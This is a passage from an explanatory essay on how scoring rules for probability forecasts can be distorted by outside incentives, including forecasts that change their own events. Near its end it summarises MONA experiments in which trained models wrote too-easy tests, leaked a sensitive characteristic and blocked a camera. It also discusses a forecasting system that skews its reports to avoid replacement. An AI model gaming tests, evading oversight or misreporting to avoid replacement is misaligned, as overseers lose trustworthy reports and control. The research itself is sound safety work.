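The paper also extends its local result to smooth curves, replacing the penalty of m per unit with a curvature of m near the boundary. This has the same problem. If the forecaster could gain 0.02 by crossing, the formula requires m = 2 to prevent crossings from more than 1 point away. The Brier reward has a curvature of 2, but a 1-point misreport loses only 0.0001, and the forecaster would cross from as far as 14 points away. Smooth curvature can reduce the distance from which a bonus makes crossing worthwhile, but only a kink makes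 the loss from crossing proportional to the distance.

Boutilier suggests that designers fit a curve to the decisions at hand, bending it most around the boundaries where a wrong decision would do the most harm. More bending generally raises the expected payment to the forecaster, so the decision maker has to weigh better protection against the higher payment. She also has to know where the boundaries are, which is realistic for one mayor with one ceremony but not for a public forecast with thousands of users.

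### Exponential rules for forecasts that change events

To keep errors small when a forecast influences its own event, the designer needs a curve on which the ratio G′(r)/G″(r) is small everywhere, whereas under the Brier reward its size reaches one half at the ends of the scale. An exponential keeps the ratio small because it grows at a rate proportional to its own size. If

G′(r) = exp(Kr)

then G″(r) = K·exp(Kr), and the ratio is 1/K at every report. When the best report is strictly between 0 and 1, its error is therefore the influence slope divided by K.

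Oesterheld and colleagues use this rule to prove that, for two outcomes and any limit on the forecaster's influence, a designer can choose a proper rule that keeps the error below any given level. If the influence slope is always below 1, the designer can also bring the report as close as they like to the only fixed point. With an influence slope of 0.1 and K = 20, the error is half a percentage point, compared with as much as 5 points under the Brier reward.

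The proof works because it compares the slope and curvature at the same report. A cruder bound, the largest slope anywhere divided by the smallest curvature anywhere, can't become arbitrarily small under any rule. For two outcomes it is at least one half, because the slope must rise by at least the smallest curvature between reports of 0 and 1. The Brier reward reaches one half, so no rule improves on it by this measure.

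The exponential rule achieves its accuracy by penalising misreports very unevenly. With K = 20, its curvature at 0.9 is about 9 million times its curvature at 0.1. If the designer scales the rule to keep scores between 0 and 1, the curvature is about 2.7 at 0.9 but only 0.0000003 at 0.1. An outside reward equal to one millionth of the reported probability would then move a forecaster with a belief of 0.1 to report about 0.25, but would hardly change the report of one with a belief of 0.9. To penalise small misreports near 0.1 as strongly as the Brier reward does, the designer would have to raise the maximum score from 1 to about 6.6 million.

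Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the rule impractical. Nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. An AI model trained with such a rule might also become much worse at predicting probabilities near one half, because errors there would barely affect its score. With K = 20, the penalty for a small misreport is about 28 times as large at two thirds as at one half, and the gap widens quickly as K grows.

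They also prove that any rule with similar guarantees must penalise small misreports unevenly across beliefs. For a given limit on influence, the ratio between the highest and lowest penalties for a small misreport grows at least exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even among beliefs well away from 0 and 1. With an influence slope of up to 0.1 and a permitted error of 0.05 percentage points, their formula implies that the penalty is at least 13,000 times as large at some beliefs between 0.1 and 0.9 as at others. With a permitted error of 0.5 percentage points, the formula gives an uninformative ratio below 1.

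That leaves room for rules that are less lopsided than the exponential at practical levels of accuracy. One possibility is a symmetric curve whose slope is proportional to

exp(K(r − 0.5)) − exp(−K(r − 0.5))

This rule's slope is never more than 1/K of its curvature, so it has the same upper limit on error. With K = 20, its curvature at 0.1 and 0.9 is about 1,500 times its curvature at 0.5, instead of the millionfold differences above, and the rule is now weakest near 0.5. If scores stay between 0 and 1, an outside reward of 0.001 times the report leads a forecaster who believes 0.5 to report about 0.61. Under the Brier reward, it would move the same forecaster's report by a twentieth of a percentage point.

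Neither curve stops the forecaster from choosing among fixed points. In the bank-run example, the forecaster's best report under the exponential rule with K = 20 is about 0.95, which makes the probability of a run about 0.93. Since G′ is positive everywhere, the forecaster scores higher if the event happens, whatever it reports. A designer could reverse this incentive by applying the rule to the probability that there is no run.

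### Why three outcomes are harder

With three outcomes, a report is a point in a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above the triangle. Reports with equal honest scores lie on the same contour line of G. At each report, the score gives the forecaster an incentive to move the true probabilities uphill, where an honest forecast would score higher.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case in which the true probabilities respond to the report, moving uphill when the forecaster moves her report sideways along a contour of the surface. Her gain is proportional to the surface's steepness, and her loss depends on how much the slope changes as she moves sideways. With two outcomes there is no sideways direction, and a designer can make the slope change as quickly as necessary.

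With three outcomes, geometry limits how quickly the slope can change. The proof uses a circle inside the triangle and the point on it where G is highest. The contour through that point encloses the circle, so it can't bend more sharply there than the circle does. The uphill direction therefore turns slowly along a stretch of this contour, and the loss from a misreport along it is limited by the steepness of the surface. Making the surface steeper increases the gain and the loss together, just as multiplying the whole score does.

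The result is a minimum error proportional to the forecaster's influence, whatever the rule. When the influence is weak, the proof gives a minimum L2 error of about 0.013 times the strength of the influence. The corresponding upper bound for the Brier score with three outcomes is about 0.82 times that strength, some 64 times larger. The theorem rules out arbitrarily small errors, but a rule much better than the Brier score could still exist for three outcomes. A user who needs to know about only one of the outcomes could also ask a yes-or-no question about it, and the two-outcome results would apply.

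### Rules that reward effort

Designers also sometimes reshape a scoring rule to make forecasters gather more information. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, studied this problem after standard rules failed to motivate students to grade one another's work carefully. In their model, a forecaster chooses whether to make an effort that gives her new information. They look for the rule, with scores between 0 and 1, under which making the effort raises her expected score the most.

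For a single yes-or-no event, the best rule is V-shaped, with its kink at the belief she would hold without any effort. In the earlier radar example, where a look moves her belief from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8, this rule is the zero-one score. Looking raises her expected score by 0.3 under the zero-one score and by 0.09 under the Brier reward. If the radar would move her belief only to 0.49 or 0.51, the gains are 0.01 and 0.0001, so the V-shaped rule rewards looking a hundred times as much. Li and colleagues show that the quadratic rule can be arbitrarily far from the best rule for a particular case. But it is within a constant factor of the best single rule for a designer who doesn't know the forecaster's starting belief.

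A V-shaped rule has all its curvature at the kink, so a forecaster who has looked at the radar and believes 0.8 expects the same score if she reports 0.99. Li and colleagues point out that adding an arbitrarily small share of a strictly proper rule makes her true belief the only report that maximises her expected score. That is enough in their model, where she has no outside incentive. But if 99 per cent of the score comes from the V-shaped rule and 1 per cent from the Brier reward, the curvature away from the kink is only 0.02. An outside reward of 0.001 times the report then shifts her best report by 5 percentage points, a hundred times as far as under the Brier reward alone.

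The coin-flipping model of Neyman and colleagues leads to smoother rules. A forecaster who has already flipped the coin n times gains about p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2n²) in expected score from one more flip. If each flip costs c, she therefore stops after about

√(p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2c))

flips. Her typical error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of flips, so it falls only with the fourth root of the curvature. Multiplying the score by 16 halves this error, whereas it cuts the distortion from an evenly rising outside reward to a sixteenth. A larger score is thus much better at resisting a small fixed bribe than at encouraging research.

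Doubling any rule strengthens its incentive, so Neyman and colleagues first put all rules on a common scale, where a report of 0.5 earns 0 and a forecaster who always knows the coin's exact bias earns 1 on average. When each flip costs little, the forecaster's expected absolute error is larger than under the best possible rule by about 3 per cent with the log score, 10 per cent with the quadratic rule and 17 per cent with the spherical rule. These differences are small because the fourth root dampens the effect of a rule's shape.

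The best shape also depends on which errors the designer wants to avoid. A rule meant to minimise the average absolute error should have almost 11 times as much curvature at 0.9 as at 0.5. A rule meant above all to avoid unusually large errors should have curvature proportional to p(1 − p), which is only about a third as high at 0.9 as at 0.5. The first shape would also help protect forecasts of rare events against an outside reward, but the second would leave them more exposed.

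The table sets each change to the rule against each kind of incentive, for events with two outcomes.

| Incentive | Multiplying the score by k | Increasing the curvature near the belief | Adding a kink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reward that rises evenly with the report | Distortion falls to 1/k | Distortion falls in proportion; if scores have a ceiling, it rises at other beliefs | Helps only beliefs close to the kink |
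| Bonus at a known threshold | Reach falls to 1/√k | Reach falls with the square root of the curvature | At the threshold, reach becomes proportional to the bonus |
| Influence on the event itself | No effect | Helps only if curvature grows faster than the stake G′, as under exponential rules | Can increase the error by raising the stake |
| Later scores on the same scale | No effect | Helps only if the value of later scores grows more slowly than today's curvature | Can increase the distortion by raising the value of later scores |

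## Can the competing incentive be removed instead?

Suppose the mayor knows that her forecaster gets a kickback worth 0.01, on the scale of the Brier reward, whenever she holds the ceremony in the banquet hall. She can keep the scoring rule and deduct 0.01 from the forecaster's pay each time she books the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, so only the Brier reward depends on the report, and the forecaster does best by reporting honestly.

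Boutilier calls this a compensation rule. He proves that when a forecaster has a stake in the decision, a payment scheme makes honesty optimal only if it amounts to a proper score minus her benefit from the decision. If that benefit also depends on the weather, the deduction must too. The mayor can keep her threshold secret, because she only has to promise to deduct whatever benefit the forecaster gets from her decision.

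If the mayor cancels out the kickback, the forecaster may prefer not to take part. Suppose the kickback is $500, and the mayor pays $100 times the Brier reward, minus $500 if the ceremony is in the hall. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.2 expects $84 from an honest report, which sends the ceremony to the park. If she thinks the mayor would book the hall without a forecast, she expects $500 from staying silent. To ensure that she never gains by refusing, the mayor has to add $425 to every payment, which in effect replaces the lost kickback whenever the ceremony is in the park. Boutilier therefore advises decision makers to consult experts who share their interests, experts with little at stake, or employees whom they can require to forecast. When several experts revise the same forecast in turn, the subsidy seems to grow in proportion to their number.

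Any error in the estimated benefit leaves a small outside incentive, as with the mayor's uncertainty earlier. To cut the largest misreport from 10 points to 1, she has to know the kickback to within 1 per cent. The estimate can be less precise when the incentive rises evenly with the report. If the umbrella seller pays 0.1 times the report and the forecaster's employer deducts 0.09 times it, the distortion falls from 5 points to half a point.

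A developer could do the same in training by subtracting the amount that raters add for stated confidence. But raters may reward confidence more on some questions than on others, so a single average deduction would be too large for some questions and too small for the rest.

A bribe can be easier to remove than an expert's own interest, because the person paying it wants to make a profit. Wüthrich and colleagues study a briber who pays experts in proportion to a city's total investment. In their flood-barrier example, a bribe of $1,000 per million dollars invested leads one expert to exaggerate enough to raise spending by $300,000. The city invests at least $30 million, so the bribe costs the construction company at least $30,000. The company profits only if it earns more than 10 cents on each extra dollar of spending.

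Offering a lower rate doesn't help the company, because halving the rate halves both the bribe and the extra spending. If the city doubles its budget for paying experts, the company has to earn more than 20 cents on the dollar. This protection would be weaker if the company could pay only for spending above the level that honest reports would have produced, because the same exaggeration would then cost it just $300.

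### Asking which action to take

A forecaster who cares only about her score can still have an interest in which decision is made. For example, a company might ask her for the chance that each of two advertising campaigns would reach a sales target, then run only the one with the higher reported chance. The true chances are 0.5 and 0.25. If she reports both honestly, the company runs the first campaign and her expected Brier reward is 0.75. If she instead reports 0.2 for the first, the company runs the second, and her false report is never tested. The second campaign's result is easier to predict, so her expected reward rises to 0.8125.

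Boeken and colleagues use these probabilities in an example adapted from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, which first analysed the problem formally. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes a solution from that 2010 paper. The expert gets the same reward as in RLCR, which rewards success as well as accuracy. If she is honest, she expects a reward of p², which is 0.25 for the first campaign and about 0.06 for the second, so she no longer gains by hiding the better one.

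The company gives up reliable information about the campaign it rejects, because the expert can report anything below 0.5 for the second campaign without changing her expected score. Othman and Sandholm showed that every rule that picks an action without randomising has this kind of problem.

An outside interest can still lead the expert to underrate the better campaign so that the worse one is chosen. Doing so lowers her expected score by the difference between the two campaigns' values of p². If the chances are 0.50 and 0.49, that difference is 0.0099, and a kickback of 0.01 can change her recommendation. If they are 0.50 and 0.45, the difference is 0.0475, and the same kickback is too small. The loss is roughly proportional to the gap between the campaigns' chances, as it is at a kink in the scoring rule.

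Chen and Kash show how to get honest forecasts for every action by randomising the decision. Suppose the company usually runs the campaign with the higher reported chance but sometimes runs the other, and divides the expert's Brier reward by the probability of choosing the campaign it ran. If a campaign is chosen a tenth of the time, the expert earns ten times the usual reward when it runs. These choice probabilities cancel in the expected score, which becomes the sum of the expected Brier rewards for the two campaigns, so the expert can't raise it by steering the choice.

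The company has to run the worse campaign some of the time. It can do so rarely, but the payments on those occasions then become very large. If no payment can exceed 1, the company has to scale all of them down, which flattens the expected score. The table shows the trade-off for campaigns with chances of 0.5 and 0.25. The last column assumes an outside reward of 0.001 times one of the reports.

| Chance of running the lower-rated campaign | Average loss in chance of success, in points | Distortion with payments capped at 1, in points |
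|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 5 |

Boutilier suggests randomising for another reason, to weaken a forecaster's own interest in the decision. Suppose the mayor's chance of booking the hall rises evenly from 0 to 1 as the reported chance of rain goes from 0.2 to 0.4. A kickback of 0.01 is then worth 0.05 per unit of report in that range, which shifts the report by 2.5 percentage points, whereas a sharp threshold allows shifts of up to 10. By the distortion formula, a smooth rule can only make the misreport smaller, although Boutilier says that a rule with enough curvature could restore full honesty. Randomising also raises the mayor's expected cost, by $125 after an honest report of 0.25, because she then books the hall a quarter of the time.

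### Paying in shares

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result for a company that always follows the recommendation. They prove that every proper scheme amounts to giving or selling her shares in the project. For example, suppose a whole share pays 1 if the project succeeds, and the company sells it in tiny fractions at a price per share that rises evenly from 0 to 1 as she buys. An expert who believes the chance of success is 0.7 buys until the price reaches 0.7. Her purchase reveals her belief, and because she owns part of the project, she wants the company to choose the best action.

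Her expected profit is p²/2, so this is the previous rule at half the scale, and it is just as flat near the honest report. If she buys 0.75 of a share instead of 0.7, her expected profit falls by only 0.00125.

The company can learn only the expected value of the recommended action this way. The expert buys the same number of shares for a campaign that is certain to earn $50 million as for one that is equally likely to earn nothing or $100 million. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no proper scheme can strictly reward her for reporting anything more, such as the probability of a loss, because she would then have a reason to recommend actions with predictable results. If the company consults several experts, it also has to stop them from selling shares short, since an expert who profits when the project does badly has a reason to give bad advice.

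Boeken and colleagues show how to avoid this limit when the company knows that its options differ in value by more than some minimum. It can pay the expert according to the value of the result and add a reward for accuracy no larger than that minimum. She then never gains by recommending a worse action for a better accuracy score. If the minimum is 0.02, the accuracy reward is at most 0.02 times the Brier reward. Honesty is still strictly optimal without outside incentives, but an outside reward of 0.001 times the report shifts her best report by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.05 points under the full Brier reward.

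### Conditional forecasts

When a forecast affects the event it predicts, a user can ask what will happen under each possible response to the forecast. In the earlier Covid-19 example, no single probability is correct, but each policy has a correct forecast, which is many cases without distancing and few with it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly forecasts temperatures under several air pollution scenarios.

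Boeken and colleagues show when such a question is sure to have a correct answer, assuming that the user knows which variables affect which others but not how strongly. The conditions in the question have to block every path by which the forecast could affect the event. For example, conditioning a Covid-19 forecast only on official policy leaves one path open if a frightening forecast also makes people stay at home without an order.

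A score may not reward the correct answer even when one exists. The expert with two campaigns already gives conditional forecasts, but she still gains by steering the company towards the predictable campaign. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules fail in this way unless there are restrictions on how forecasts affect actions.

Their other remedy changes what the score measures. If q is the event's probability after the forecaster reports r, her expected Brier reward is

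1 − (r − q)² − q(1 − q)

The first deduction is for inaccuracy. The second is for unpredictability, and she can reduce it by using her forecast to push q towards 0 or 1. Boeken and colleagues score only an estimate of the first. This requires at least two independent outcomes that follow the same forecast under the same conditions. With exactly two, y₁ and y₂, their estimate simplifies to

(r − y₁)(r − y₂)

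The average of this product is (r − q)², because the outcomes are independent. Suppose a forecaster reports 0.7 for two similar theatres that each have a 0.7 chance of opening. Her penalty is 0.09 if both open, −0.21 if one does and 0.49 if neither does, so her average penalty is zero. The theatre forecaster did best to report 0.725 under the ordinary Brier reward, but under this penalty she does best to report 0.7, because she gains nothing from making the theatres' prospects more predictable.

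The method needs repeated events, so it cannot score a forecast of a single election. It also leaves the forecaster indifferent among fixed points. In the bank-run example, reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all have an expected penalty of zero. An outside reward of 0.0001 times the report is enough to make the forecaster report a probability near 0.9, which makes a run likely.

### Training that takes the outcome as given

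A developer can also train a forecaster so that it is never rewarded for influencing the event it forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss several methods that hold the event's probability fixed while adjusting the report. A report is performatively stable if it is the best response to the probability it produces. Under a strictly proper rule, the best response to any fixed probability is to report it, so the stable reports are exactly the fixed points, where the report equals the probability it produces.

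One method is repeated risk minimisation. The forecaster makes a report, observes the resulting probability, and reports that probability next. In the theatre example, a first report of 0.5 makes the chance of opening 0.68. Reporting 0.68 makes it 0.698, and the reports soon settle at 0.7.

In the bank-run example, the starting report determines where the process ends. If the first report is 0.59, later reports fall towards 0.1, but if it is 0.61, they rise towards 0.9. Reports move away from 0.6 because the influence slope there is above 1, so each round magnifies any small departure. The forecaster isn't choosing the run to improve its score, but the method doesn't favour the calm outcome either. A developer who knew how readers would react could choose the starting point, but that would mean deciding which outcome to aim for.

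Ordinary gradient training, which gives a report no credit for its later effects, gives it none for its influence on the event either. On average it moves the report at the rate

G″(r)(f(r) − r)

which is zero only at a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can bring back the reward for influence, because it compares the total scores that different reports received. So can a search over training settings that keeps whichever version scores best overall.

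Another approach is no-regret learning. Regret is the difference between the forecaster's total score and the total that the best alternative reports would have earned on the same events. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version, the alternative forecaster sees each published report r and is scored on the events that followed it, so its own reports cannot influence those events. Its best choice is to report f(r). They prove that average regret shrinks to zero exactly when the average score loss does.

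Because the expected score changes little near the honest report, low regret only weakly guarantees accuracy. Under the Brier reward, the expected regret from one forecast is the square of its error. If total regret after T forecasts is √T, average regret after 10,000 forecasts is 0.01, which allows a typical error of 10 percentage points. Reducing the typical error to 1 point takes 100 million forecasts.

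Oesterheld and colleagues also show that a prediction market settles close to a fixed point if each trader has little effect on the price. A small trader can profit by correcting the price but gains almost nothing by influencing the event.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

A counterfactual oracle, which Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed in 2017, earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. For example, a random device might hide one answer in a hundred. Users read the other ninety-nine, and the developer scores the hidden one once the outcome is known. The oracle doesn't know which answers will be hidden, so it does best to give the probability that the event would have if nobody saw the forecast.

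The oracle reports the probability of an event when no one reads the forecast, which can be wrong for people who do read it. For example, if the chance of a bank run is 0.3 without a forecast, the oracle reports 0.3, even if readers' reactions lower the chance to 0.246. The method also works only for outcomes that users can tolerate facing without a forecast from time to time.

Scoring so few answers makes other incentives relatively stronger. Suppose readers' approval is worth 0.001 times the report, and the oracle gets the Brier reward for one answer in a hundred. Its expected score has a hundredth of the usual curvature, so the report moves by about 5 percentage points instead of 0.05. The developer can restore the usual curvature by multiplying the hidden answers' scores by 100, if the scores have no upper limit.

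Chan proposes removing the score and keeping only the audits described earlier. The forecaster's fixed payment gives her no stake in the event, so the audit penalty makes honesty optimal. By contrast, if the theatre forecaster earns the Brier reward and also faces an expected audit penalty of (r − p)², her best report is 0.711.

Audits require someone to know, at least roughly, what the right forecast was. Chan acknowledges this and says it is unclear how to impose a penalty on an algorithm. The audit penalty is also flat near the honest report, so an outside reward of 0.02 times the report would still shift the report by 1 percentage point. An honest report in Chan's sense can also be inaccurate. For example, in the election model where confident forecasts keep supporters at home, a favourite's chance falls from 0.7 to 0.668 once the forecaster announces 0.7.

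### Competing forecasters

Boeken and colleagues mention another solution, from a 2025 paper by Rubi Hudson, in which forecasters play a zero-sum game, each earning her own score minus her rival's. In the campaign example, suppose both experts know the true chances and one is honest. If the other expert steers the company towards the predictable second campaign, both scores rise equally, so she gains nothing. If she misreports the chances for the campaign that runs, she falls behind.

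The same subtraction helps when a forecast changes its own event. Suppose donors respond to the average of two forecasts about the theatre, and one forecaster reports 0.7. If the other reports 0.71, she scores 0.00009 less than the first. A single forecaster given the Brier reward would gain 0.00032 by moving from 0.7 to 0.71.

The argument assumes that the rival knows as much as she does. If he wrongly believes that the second campaign has a 0.45 chance of success, she gains 0.04 over him whenever that campaign runs. She can get it chosen by reporting a very low chance of success for the first campaign. Zero-sum scoring can therefore lead experts to steer decisions towards options their rivals have misjudged.

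In the bank-run example, two equally informed forecasters would not both report 0.9. If one switched to 0.1, the average report of 0.5 would make the probability of a run 0.476, which is closer to her report than to her rival's. Both can settle at 0.1, where neither gains by switching, but only because of how readers react. If the middle fixed point were at 0.4 instead of 0.6, the same calculation would lead them to predict a run.

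In Hudson's experiments in a toy environment, training on the zero-sum objective made predictions more accurate and led to better decisions. It could also remove manipulation the forecasters had already learned. But subtracting a rival's score doesn't change how a forecaster's own score responds to her report, so the umbrella contract would still shift her report by 5 points.

### Short-sighted training

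If the competing incentive comes from later rewards, a developer can try to train a system that ignores them. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to do this in *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of whether it is a good step towards the long-term goal. A step that sets up a later exploit therefore gets no credit for doing so unless the overseer approves of it.

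The MONA paper tests the method in three settings where a system could raise its reward through a multi-step plan. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. In another, a model reviewing loan applications could pass on information about a sensitive characteristic that it was not supposed to use. In the third, an agent in a grid world could block a camera and then collect more reward than its designers intended. Ordinary training led to the unwanted plan in each setting, and MONA largely prevented it.

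None of these systems reported probabilities that were scored with a proper scoring rule, so the results don't show how much MONA would reduce the distortion in a forecaster's probabilities. The overseer's approval can also be a competing incentive, but it is given immediately, so the developer can examine it more easily than a reward that arrives months later.

A forecaster that is only approximately short-sighted still misreports. The table uses two earlier examples, the system facing replacement and the forecaster with a newspaper column, both with a discount factor of 0.99. It shows what happens if each counts later rewards at only a fraction of their value.

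| Fraction of later rewards that counts | Replacement: distortion, in points | Newspaper column: largest shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.039 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distortion from a smooth incentive shrinks in proportion to the fraction of later rewards that count, and the largest shift at a threshold shrinks with the square root of that fraction. Both are hard to detect from the score. When a tenth of the later rewards count, the distortion in the replacement example is 0.39 percentage points, which lowers the present expected score by only 0.000015.

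The distortion depends on the fraction of the stake that the system counts, multiplied by the size of the stake. If the stake in the replacement example also included the future rewards of 99 copies that the developer would replace along with the system, it would be 100 times as large. Counting only 1 per cent of that stake would then bring back the full distortion of 3.9 points.
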